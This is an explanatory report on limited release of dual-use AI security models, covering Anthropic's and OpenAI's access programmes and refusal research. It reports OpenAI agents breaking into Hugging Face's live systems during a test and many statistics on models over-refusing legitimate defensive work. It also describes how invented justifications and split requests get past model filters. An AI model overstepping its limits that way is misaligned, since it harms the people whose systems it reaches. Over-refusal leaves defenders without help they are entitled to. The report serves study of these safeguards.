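# Limited release of dual-use AI security tools and the role of outside testing

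## What dual-use security tools are and how their release can be limited

Computer security has always had dual-use tools, which can serve both protection and harm. A program that searches software for weaknesses is useful to the people who maintain that software and to those who want to break into it, and both can run it in the same way. The standard older example is the fuzzer, which feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes. When large-scale fuzzing began, some people worried that it would help attackers find weaknesses faster. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it did, but fuzzers have since become an ordinary part of how open-source projects defend themselves.

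AI language models now raise the same worry in a stronger form, because the best of them can find a weakness in source code and write a working attack on it. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic describe one such model, the company's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not explicitly train it for these abilities. They came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, which also made the model better at repairing software. The developer of such a model has no obvious way to remove the harmful abilities and keep the useful ones, but it can decide who uses the model and on what terms.

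### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. In March 2026, Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, used Claude to find one in FreeBSD, a free operating system. The flaw affected every supported version, and FreeBSD (2026) credited him in the security advisory it issued on March 26.

The flaw was in code that checks the signature on incoming network messages. The code copied part of each message into a fixed-size space in memory without first checking the length. According to Anthropic's report on the flaw, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, 96 bytes of that space were free and a message could supply up to 400, so an attacker could overwrite the next 304 bytes with anything they liked.

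Discovery is the step at which a model helps attackers and defenders equally, because both can use the same procedure. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple method. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system, ask the model in a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability, and leave it to read the code, look for possible flaws and test them by running the program. The model first scores each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then work on separate files, starting with the most promising, and a final copy judges whether each reported bug is real and important.

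The next step is to build an exploit, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to attack. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers apart on a shared cloud computer, but could not build a working exploit for it. The FreeBSD flaw was more serious. The developer who repaired it, markj (2026), wrote in *rpcsec_gss* that an attacker could run their own code on the machine without logging in. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026) is narrower and, for the core of the operating system, limits this to users who have logged in. Mythos Preview later wrote, without human help, an exploit for FreeBSD's file-sharing server, the component that exposes this flaw to the network. The exploit gave full control to users who had not logged in. Such help benefits attackers, but defenders want exploits too, because a working one settles whether a flaw is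 real and how urgently it needs repair.

An honest finder then tells the maintainer, the person or group responsible for the software. In open-source projects, this is often an unpaid volunteer. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes details only after an agreed period, called the disclosure window. Anthropic's window is at most 90 days plus 45. Attackers skip this step and keep the flaw as a zero-day, meaning one that nobody else knows about. A model's help with reporting, such as writing a clear report with steps to reproduce the fault, therefore benefits only defenders. It also adds to their workload, because models produce reports faster than people can check them. Anthropic pays contractors to check reports by hand before sending them, to avoid swamping maintainers. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, maintainers had fully patched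 fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

A patch is a change to the software that removes a vulnerability. Markj wrote FreeBSD's patch on March 24, adding a check that the copied data will fit. The same day, FreeBSD reserved a number for a CVE record, the public catalogue entry that identifies one vulnerability. Two days later it released the corrected code, and about three hours after that, the advisory. A model can help write a patch, but publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The flaw is then an N-day, known but still open on every machine that lacks the patch. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could also turn N-days into exploits, so an attacker with a good model can start from the patch itself.

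A patch protects a server only once its administrator installs it. Public agencies help pass on the warnings. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has the same date as FreeBSD's advisory. A model that finds flaws quickly does little to make administrators install patches sooner, and if an attacker uses it, administrators have less time to act.

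### The forms of release

Much of the vocabulary for limiting access to a model comes from two works. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that developers let people use a model in limited ways without giving them the means to copy or alter it.

What a developer can still do after release depends mainly on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the host can monitor and cap usage, detect unusual patterns, cut off an account, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer can't do any of this with a downloaded copy.

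*Staged release* means release to successively larger groups, or of successively stronger versions, over time. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a cautious version in which a few chosen users start with a hosted model that the developer can update or retire if something goes wrong. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) suggests giving auditors and expert testers access before the public, so that their findings can shape the safeguards for the next stage. The developer can withdraw hosted access, but once people have downloaded a model, it can only decline to proceed to the next stage. A leak can remove even that choice. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the model itself, and the model leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman.

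*Gated release* admits only users whom the developer or a government has approved. Anthropic chose this for Mythos Preview, which it opened to roughly 50 organisations under the name Project Glasswing, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. A host that knows its users can tie suspicious activity to a name and withdraw its approval, though it cannot see all use, since approved users may share a password or a screen. A gate is attractive for a dual-use tool because it screens users rather than requests. Shevlane gives the example of a developer who does not want a language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer can vet users and turn away those who want it for diagnosis, instead of removing medical text from the training data. In security, a defender and an attacker may type identical requests, which gives a filter on requests much less information to work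 with.

*Paywalled release* gives access to anyone who can pay, though the price or plan shuts many users out. The host can still monitor and suspend accounts, but it does not vet users first. A well-funded criminal group may get access while a volunteer maintainer cannot afford it.

With *output-only access*, users receive finished results, such as a suggested patch, and cannot instruct the model freely. The developer writes the instructions, can inspect every result before sending it, and can stop sending results at any time, though it cannot recall those already sent. FreeBSD's developers were in a similar position in March 2026, when they could act on Carlini's report without using Claude. The weakness of this approach is that the results can themselves be dual-use, since a report detailed enough for a maintainer to reproduce a fault is also detailed enough for an attacker who obtains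 it.

A model has *open weights* when anyone can download its parameters, the numbers set during training, and run or alter it. The developer cannot monitor how those copies are used or recall them. Many safeguards come from training, and further training can undo them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large version of Llama 2, an open-weight model, with less than $200 of computing. They also acknowledge that open weights have benefits, including private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a handful of companies.

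Publishing most of a model and holding back one piece gives a developer less control than hosting the model does. Researchers at Microsoft tried this with a chatbot called DialoGPT. Because its replies were often offensive, they released the model without the final piece of code that produces text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could use it fully. Shevlane sees this as a general problem with practical know-how, since anyone who knows enough for the good uses also knows enough for the bad ones.

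When limiting a tool's release works, it gives chosen defenders a head start, a period in which they have a capability that attackers lack. The head start ends when attackers get access to the tool or to a substitute, meaning another model or system good enough for the task. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, learned in 2019 how quickly substitutes can arrive.

### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with a page or more of plausible prose, which was startling at the time. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

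OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains the limited release by citing the risk that people would use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as fake news, impersonation and spam. This reason was unrelated to software security. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure of it. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss the issue. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers thought this a smart precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

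In May OpenAI named the approach "staged release" and published the second of four sizes, which had 355 million parameters, up from 124 million in the first. (Its early posts gave slightly lower counts.) The 774-million-parameter version followed in August and the full model in November. Because each version was released as a download, OpenAI could have stopped releasing larger ones at any point but could not have withdrawn those already published.

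Between stages, OpenAI relied on outside testing, meaning testing by people who neither built the model nor answer to its developer. In August it named four partners that could study the unreleased full model. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software can detect the model's output.

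Meanwhile, others were rebuilding GPT-2, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done it. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had trained a full-size version using free computing from Google and planned to publish it. His model turned out to be much weaker than he had thought. On LAMBADA, a standard test of word prediction, it had a perplexity (a measure of error) of 109, against 8.6 for GPT-2. In his *Addendum*, he blamed quirks in his training setup that he believed were easy to fix. He still withheld the model because he had come to believe that a habit of caution among researchers mattered more than this one release.

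In August, two master's students at Brown University put their own full-sized version of OpenAI's model online. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no earlier experience with language models and used computing worth about $50,000. They gathered training text by following links from the discussion site Reddit, as OpenAI had, and adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Their results came close to OpenAI's on most test sets. They justified the release by arguing that many people could do the same and that such models were also the best available way to counter machine-written text. Salesforce, a software company, published a slightly larger model in September. OpenAI's head start had lasted about six months and ended before its own release schedule did.

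When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers in the Cornell study had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to release. However, the Middlebury group had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which was not enough to rely on alone. OpenAI also conceded that determined people could rebuild such models whether or not it released them. It still considered staged release worthwhile. In August it had judged coordination between laboratories "difficult, but possible", and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its longer account, describes the pauses between stages as time to weigh risks and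 benefits.

It is hard to conclude much more from the episode, because an absence of misuse would be equally expected if the delay had worked or if the danger had been slight from the start, and nobody can rerun 2019 with an immediate release. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a retrospective essay by Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI at the time and later moved to Anthropic. Clark thought that the dangers informed people forecast do tend to arrive, but that forecasters have a poor record on when, at what scale and how severely. The comparison with security models is also limited because nobody had anything to patch in 2019. People used the delay for research and discussion, whereas defenders with early access to a model like Mythos Preview can use that time to remove flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit.

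### Timeline

- February 14, 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model.
- November 5, 2019: OpenAI publishes the full GPT-2, the last stage of its staged release.
- April 7, 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and opens it only to selected organisations.
- April 14, 2026: OpenAI announces GPT-5.4-Cyber, a security model that it also keeps from the general public.
- May 7, 2026: OpenAI announces GPT-5.5-Cyber.
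- June 12, 2026: The US government directs Anthropic to withdraw two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- June 26, 2026: OpenAI begins a limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- August 21, 2026: Anthropic brings Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its security product.
- November 30, 2026: Anthropic announces a pause on general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones.
- December 5, 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement on weaknesses that their unreleased models have found in cryptography.

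## How the access programmes work and whom they let in

Much everyday security work, such as reviewing code or fixing a known bug, can be done with an ordinary account on a leading AI model. Anthropic and OpenAI both put automatic filters on their public models to stop requests that come close to an attack. Both also run programmes that give users they have checked looser filters or access to a stronger model. Both companies revised these programmes repeatedly during 2026.

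### Anthropic's programmes

Project Glasswing admits few users but lets them instruct the model directly. Anthropic started it in April with roughly 50 organisations, though Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported about 40. In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic chooses organisations mainly by how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The June group filled gaps in the programme's coverage of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many of its members maintain code that other organisations and governments rely on.

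Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, presumably because an intruder in a partner's network might reach the model. Partners used Mythos Preview to scan their own code, write patches and check software before releasing it. Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits for this work and priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. At those prices, a job that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million costs $375.

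Security teams that don't protect systems on that scale can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. For accepted organisations, Anthropic relaxes the filters on Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, which are less capable than Mythos, so their teams are interrupted less often when working on systems they are authorised to protect. The programme did not yet include Mythos on August 21, when Anthropic described its plans in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). It planned to permit more kinds of work on Opus and Sonnet within weeks, and later to give verified teams Mythos-class models for defensive tasks such as confirming that a reported vulnerability is real.

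Everyone else could use Claude Fable 5, a broadly available version of the Mythos model that blocks dual-use security work regardless of who asks for it. A maintainer who wants to test an attack on their own code would presumably be blocked, just as an intruder would.

Claude Security, by contrast, gives its users output-only access to Mythos 5. It is open to companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan and was still in public beta in August. After an administrator switches it on, a user picks a code repository to scan. Mythos 5 reads the code and returns a list of findings, each with a category from a standard catalogue of weaknesses, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. To apply a fix, the user moves to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on the models the company already has. A person must approve every patch. Anthropic bills the scan as ordinary token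 use, with no extra fee.

Anthropic's reason for this design is that a malicious user can steer a model only by instructing it directly. The company was also working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into their products on the same principle, with checks that the model stays within its assigned task. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a tool for scanning code that the customer owns, but unless Anthropic checks ownership, a customer could copy a popular open-source project into its own repository and receive a list of that project's flaws.

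Many volunteers also cannot get Claude Security because it requires an Enterprise plan. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for them, paid in Claude credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers. The first grants were to be few and large, so individual maintainers would benefit mainly through an organisation that won one.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI chose to admit more people and sort them into levels. It launched the scheme as a pilot on February 5 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it added levels, with GPT-5.4-Cyber at the top. By May it had three levels: the public model, the same model with looser filters for verified defenders, and a special model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for defenders of critical infrastructure. In August OpenAI named the two upper levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

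Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI's instructions, applicants must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They must protect their account with a hardware security key, a small physical device needed to sign in, and then pass an identity check. OpenAI gave existing users until October 1 to get a key or lose access. Completing these steps doesn't guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to security more widely.

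An organisation first fills in a form. As OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes, an outside company, Persona, then checks that the business is genuine, and OpenAI decides whether the organisation is suitable for Blue, Red or neither. Red requires the organisation to manage its staff's logins centrally. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest of the special models, requires a further approval, and by default OpenAI accepts API requests to it only from network addresses the organisation has registered.

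After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app each user must also turn on a control before making a request. Users must agree to work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. As an exception, a separate partner scheme lets approved firms build the models into security products and services, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

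OpenAI warns that no purchase or contract guarantees approval. To help approved users who cannot afford the models, the company committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and support, as described in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Critical infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can request credits through *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but these are not guaranteed either.

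OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls, but its user guides give more detail on how long data is kept than on what staff look at. Some business customers have Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not store their requests or the model's replies. Daybreak approval does not include it, so customers must ask for it separately. A project that has Zero Data Retention and uses GPT-6 Cyber must generally also accept another arrangement, Private Safety Processing. A security team therefore has to establish in advance whether it may send a client's confidential code to the model.

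By late 2026 the levels differed by model, as OpenAI's help page sets out:

| Model | Standard account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard filters | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard filters | Standard filters, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard filters | Standard filters | Fewer refusals |
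| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue had therefore become less useful. When it began in August, it loosened the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading public model. By the end of the year, individuals with Blue approval got fewer refusals only on older models. On the newest models, they had the same filters as the general public. Individuals generally couldn't apply for Red, so independent researchers had no regular way to use the newest models with looser filters.

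### One request at each level

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduces the three levels with a worked example. A user asks for a working demonstration of a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw already has a public CVE record and a patch. Defenders want such demonstrations because running one before and after patching shows whether the patch worked.

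When a user of the public model asks for a demonstration exploit, either a filter stops the conversation and suggests applying for trusted access, or the model declines to write the exploit but offers something harmless, such as a program that checks whether a system runs a vulnerable version. A verified user on the middle level gets the exploit, with written instructions and a deliberately vulnerable test server to run it on.

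The user then asks to try the exploit on a live target. At the middle level, the model refuses and offers to help find and update vulnerable systems that the user owns. At the top level, GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack and first tries it on a test service. It takes over the service and reads basic system information from it.

The wording of each request stays the same throughout, so the different outcomes depend entirely on what OpenAI has already established about the user. The outcomes are less certain in practice than in the example. OpenAI's guide for organisations suggests using the React request to check that new access works, but warns that the model may still refuse it when everything is set up correctly.

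OpenAI's later *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the access levels on a set of requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard filters and 2.0% with Blue access, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue access made almost no difference because it removes only the filter around the model, and the model's own training still leads it to decline the most attack-like requests.

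OpenAI has to train a different model to get past the second mechanism. In May it described GPT-5.5-Cyber as mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, with little difference in ability. By August it was also training GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at finding unknown flaws and writing exploits. Users now need top-level access for some extra ability as well as for the more permissive behaviour.

One of OpenAI's August examples is a request for a program that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. Both a company testing its own laptops and a thief might need such a program.

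### When legitimate work is refused

A developer that tries to stop attackers will also turn away some defenders, and some of the documented cases are serious. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's staff turned to leading models for help in responding, but the models refused critical parts of the work. The company switched to open-weight models that it ran itself (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026, *CyberDualEval*). An access programme that took several days to join would have been little use while staff were responding to the intrusion.

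In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledged that its filters could block legitimate defensive work. Security researchers approved for the top level told the company that GPT-5.5-Cyber still kept refusing their requests. The model completed only 57.3% of OpenAI's set of advanced requests.

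Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*) that Daybreak Blue closes the gap that had left Hugging Face's responders without a leading model. His claim was plausible in August, because Blue covers incident response and removed the filter on the best public model of the time. It is less plausible for the newest models, because Blue alone no longer loosens their restrictions. Blue also helps only teams that apply before an emergency.

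These errors are hard to avoid when a defender's request matches an attacker's. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* gives the example of a researcher who must reproduce a known vulnerability to patch it. Developers can try to tell defenders from attackers by examining the request more closely or checking who sent it. They could also train a model whose security knowledge they can switch off for some users.

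### Judging the request

A filter that relies on what users say about themselves is easy to fool. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) show this in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files that seem to contain passwords, copy them and erase the access logs. Each model received the same request twice, with a different introduction each time. All three refused one version and carried out the other.

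Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, propose that developers ignore the stated purpose and score the technical content. Their five scores are:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the work requires
- how much the result would improve someone's defences
- how often legitimate users make such a request

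They illustrate the first score with four requests about the same private code. Checking it for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Scanning it for common security flaws contributes a little, and writing exploits for those flaws contributes the main technical part. If the user also asks the model to find and attack vulnerable machines on the internet, the model would do nearly everything.

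The other scores can separate requests that look alike. For example, two requests ask how to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same category. The experts judged the Windows version low-risk and quite common, since administrators do this regularly. They rated the Cisco version riskier, rarer and much more demanding, partly because such devices have weaker means of detecting an intruder. A developer can use the scores to set a policy as strict as it likes. Linder and colleagues' strictest example allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate.

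This makes a policy easier to inspect and argue about, but someone still has to produce the scores. In the study, human experts did this by hand and sometimes disagreed, for instance over how much skill a task required. The method also scores one request at a time. An attacker can divide an operation into small, innocent-looking pieces, and Linder and colleagues accept that scoring alone won't catch this. They suggest combining it with checks on the user and systems that examine many requests together.

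CyberDualEval, released in November 2026, tests how well current models judge content. Saebo and colleagues, from Columbia University, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the company depthfirst, built it from 430 known flaws and practice puzzles. They turned each flaw or puzzle into three separate requests, for a total of 1,290. The first gives the model source code and asks it to find and explain a vulnerability. The second also gives it a description of the vulnerability and asks for a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. The third asks for an exploit that achieves something an attacker would want, such as running code or stealing a secret.

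The study treats all requests for analysis as safe and all requests for exploits as risky. Proofs of concept fall between the two, because some merely crash a program while others are nearly finished attacks. Three security experts graded each one from 1 to 4, with higher grades for those that left an attacker less work to do. Grades 1 and 2 counted as safe, which gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

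To check whether the grades were meaningful, the team gave two open-weight models ready-made proofs of concept and asked them to write full exploits. The proofs of concept raised one model's successes on grade 4 flaws from 15 to 26 out of 27, and the other's on grade 3 flaws from 11 to 18 out of 24. The dividing line is still partly a matter of opinion. Pairs of experts placed a flaw on the same side of it 82.4% of the time, but gave the same grade only 52.5% of the time.

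Seven of the ten models tested were closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none was a special security model. Five of the seven refused every risky request and every request for a proof of concept, including the 157 safe ones. Overall, these five refused between 28% and 62% of safe requests. Claude Opus 5.5 had the 62% rate, which implies that the model or its filter refused nearly half of the requests that asked only to find and explain a flaw. When Opus 5.5 did comply with a safe request, it succeeded 78.1% of the time, so the refusals denied users a good deal of useful help.

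The other two closed models refused less often but were hardly better at distinguishing safe proofs of concept from risky ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused about 4% of the safe ones and 13% of the risky ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the safe ones (93.0%) than the risky ones (75.8%).

To compare the models overall, Saebo and colleagues added the share of safe requests that a model accepted to the share of risky requests it refused, and subtracted 1. A perfect model scores 1. A crude rule that allows all analysis and refuses everything else scores 0.733. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored slightly lower, at 0.724. Its filter in effect distinguished explaining a flaw from demonstrating one, but showed no ability to distinguish harmless demonstrations from dangerous ones.

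The developers' filters produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. However, OpenAI's results with Blue access suggest that adjusting the filters alone would not fix the errors for the most attack-like requests, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all of those even without its filter. Some filters also acted too late. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens before a refusal, and in 12 cases Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its files before the refusal. The filter on the newer GPT-6 Astra stopped nearly every refused request immediately.

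Together, the three open-weight models refused 15 of 3,870 requests. On the tasks whose results the team could check, the models completed 62% to 68% of the safe ones and 59% to 64% of the risky ones. A defender whose request is refused by a closed model can therefore use an open-weight model instead, as Hugging Face did, and an attacker can do the same.

Saebo and colleagues also tested whether users get more help by explaining their work, and found that honest defenders gained little. For 50 of the tasks, they began each request with one of four introductions, in which the user claimed to be doing a lab assignment, working on a company's security team, testing a client's systems with permission, or measuring the abilities of AI models. Three of the five models tested barely changed their responses. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request and accepted only 37.0% to 50.7% of safe ones,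 compared with 53.4% when the user gave no explanation. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%, depending on the explanation, so an attacker could get more help from it by inventing one.

### Judging the user

The access programmes avoid this problem by checking the user outside the conversation. Anyone can claim to work in security, but an identity document, a registered business and a hardware key are harder to fake. They also give the developer someone to hold responsible. The jump from 2.0% to 95.0% in OpenAI's figures shows how much a developer will allow once it relies on these checks, but the figures don't measure how often the checks admit the wrong person or reject a good applicant.

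An identity check establishes who someone is more reliably than it predicts what they will do. Approved accounts are also valuable to thieves, which explains the hardware keys and registered network addresses. The programmes favour applicants whose standing is easy to document, and critics object that vetting and price exclude many capable defenders. Glasswing selects organisations mainly by how many people depend on their software, so a skilled independent researcher could fail to qualify and have to apply to the other programmes.

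Vetting users also does not prevent the model itself from misbehaving. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no malicious customer was involved. OpenAI accepts that a model with looser filters carries risks from its own misbehaviour as well as from misuse, and advises customers to run it in isolated environments with narrow permissions. Goller goes further, arguing that filters were never the right place to control such agents. In his view, the priority is to limit what an agent can reach inside a company's network, and the company itself has to do this. OpenAI has also tried to reduce the risk within the model. Its November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes the model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set.

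### Building capabilities that can be switched off

Both kinds of check leave the dangerous ability in the model, so someone might still use it through a clever request or a stolen account. A developer could instead give unapproved users a model that never learned the restricted subject. The surest way to do this is to remove that subject from the training text, but every combination of permitted subjects would then need its own training run, and training a leading model is very expensive.

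Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a cheaper method, which they call GRAM. Most of the team work at the company AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic. Language models consist of many layers, and each layer contains a large block of adjustable numbers that transforms whatever passes through it. GRAM places several small blocks, or modules, beside the large one, with one module for each restricted subject. The layer then adds up the results:

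h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

h_in is the layer's input and h_out is its output. E₁ is the large general block, and the other Es are the modules. Each m is 1 if its block is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1.

When the model trains on a text labelled as cybersecurity, the general block and the security module both process it. Training always adjusts the security module but adjusts the rest of the model only part of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so knowledge specific to security tends to collect in the module. When the model trains on general text, training sometimes switches on a module at random so that general ability doesn't come to depend on which modules are present.

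After training, the developer can turn the security module on for approved defenders and off for everyone else. A single model with four modules can be served in 16 combinations. A developer could also delete a module before publishing a model's weights, so that no downloaded copy would contain it.

Roland and colleagues measure how well the model predicts text on each subject and express the result as a fraction of an ordinary model's training. A score of 0.6 means that the model predicts text on that subject only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. Ideally, the score is near 1 for permitted subjects and near 0 for restricted ones.

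In a first test on children's stories, with story topics in place of dangerous subjects, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, and separate models trained on filtered text scored 0.96. On one removed topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model scored 0.65. Scores on removed topics stay far above 0 because much of the skill of predicting any story is general English.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM roughly matched separately trained models at a fifth of their training cost. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the model further on about half a million tokens of the removed subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. With a rival method that tries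 to erase knowledge after training, the extra training brought most of the knowledge back.

GRAM did better than filtering when half the training text had no subject labels, which is a realistic condition given how much text a leading model needs. Filtering lets unlabelled security text into the general model, and it scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM (lower is better). This is probably because a module that has begun to specialise also absorbs what is learned from similar text, labelled or not.

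The separation improved as the models grew, up to 5 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Leading models are far larger, and nobody knows whether the trend continues or whether the separation persists after the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues also warn that a production version would take considerable engineering.

A more basic difficulty for security models is that the experiment tested only how well a model could predict text from cybersecurity research papers. Finding a flaw in a program's code and writing an exploit takes much more than knowledge of such papers. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate a restricted ability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily. Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so switching off a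 module trained on security papers might leave most of that skill in place.

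## The case for giving defenders access first

Anthropic and OpenAI both defend their restrictions by pointing to what defenders can do before attackers catch up. Anthropic made the argument most fully, in its April announcement of Mythos Preview and its June update on Project Glasswing. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The new models make attacks much cheaper.
2. Comparable models will soon be common.
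3. Defenders can use the interval to repair important software.
4. Safeguards good enough for general release do not yet exist.
5. Access should therefore go first to organisations whose software many others rely on.

The second and third premises pull against each other, because the sooner rivals catch up, the less time defenders have for repairs.

### Cheaper attacks

Anthropic's own figures support the first premise. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The model also combined flaws in Linux into an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of a machine, in under a day and for under $2,000. These prices cover computing but not the staff who built the test setup. Anthropic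 engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack overnight and had a working one the next morning. Mythos Preview turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

AI models that can find and exploit bugs help defenders as well as attackers. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, when developers can use such models to fix bugs before releasing new code, but think attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release the models carelessly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts also leaned towards a short-term advantage for attackers.

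Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, offer a mathematical account of why equal access might favour attackers. They treat each flaw as a race. The attacker must detect the flaw and build an exploit before striking. The defender must detect it, write a patch, test the patch and release it, and then wait for users to install it. Each side attempts one step per round, and its AI model determines the chance of success. A strike in any round causes this much damage:

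damage = d × (1 − share of machines patched)

Here d is the damage an attack does when nobody has the patch. The share of patched machines starts at zero and grows by a fixed amount each round after release. If 20% of machines install the patch per round, 60% are patched after three rounds, and an attack at that point does 40% of d.

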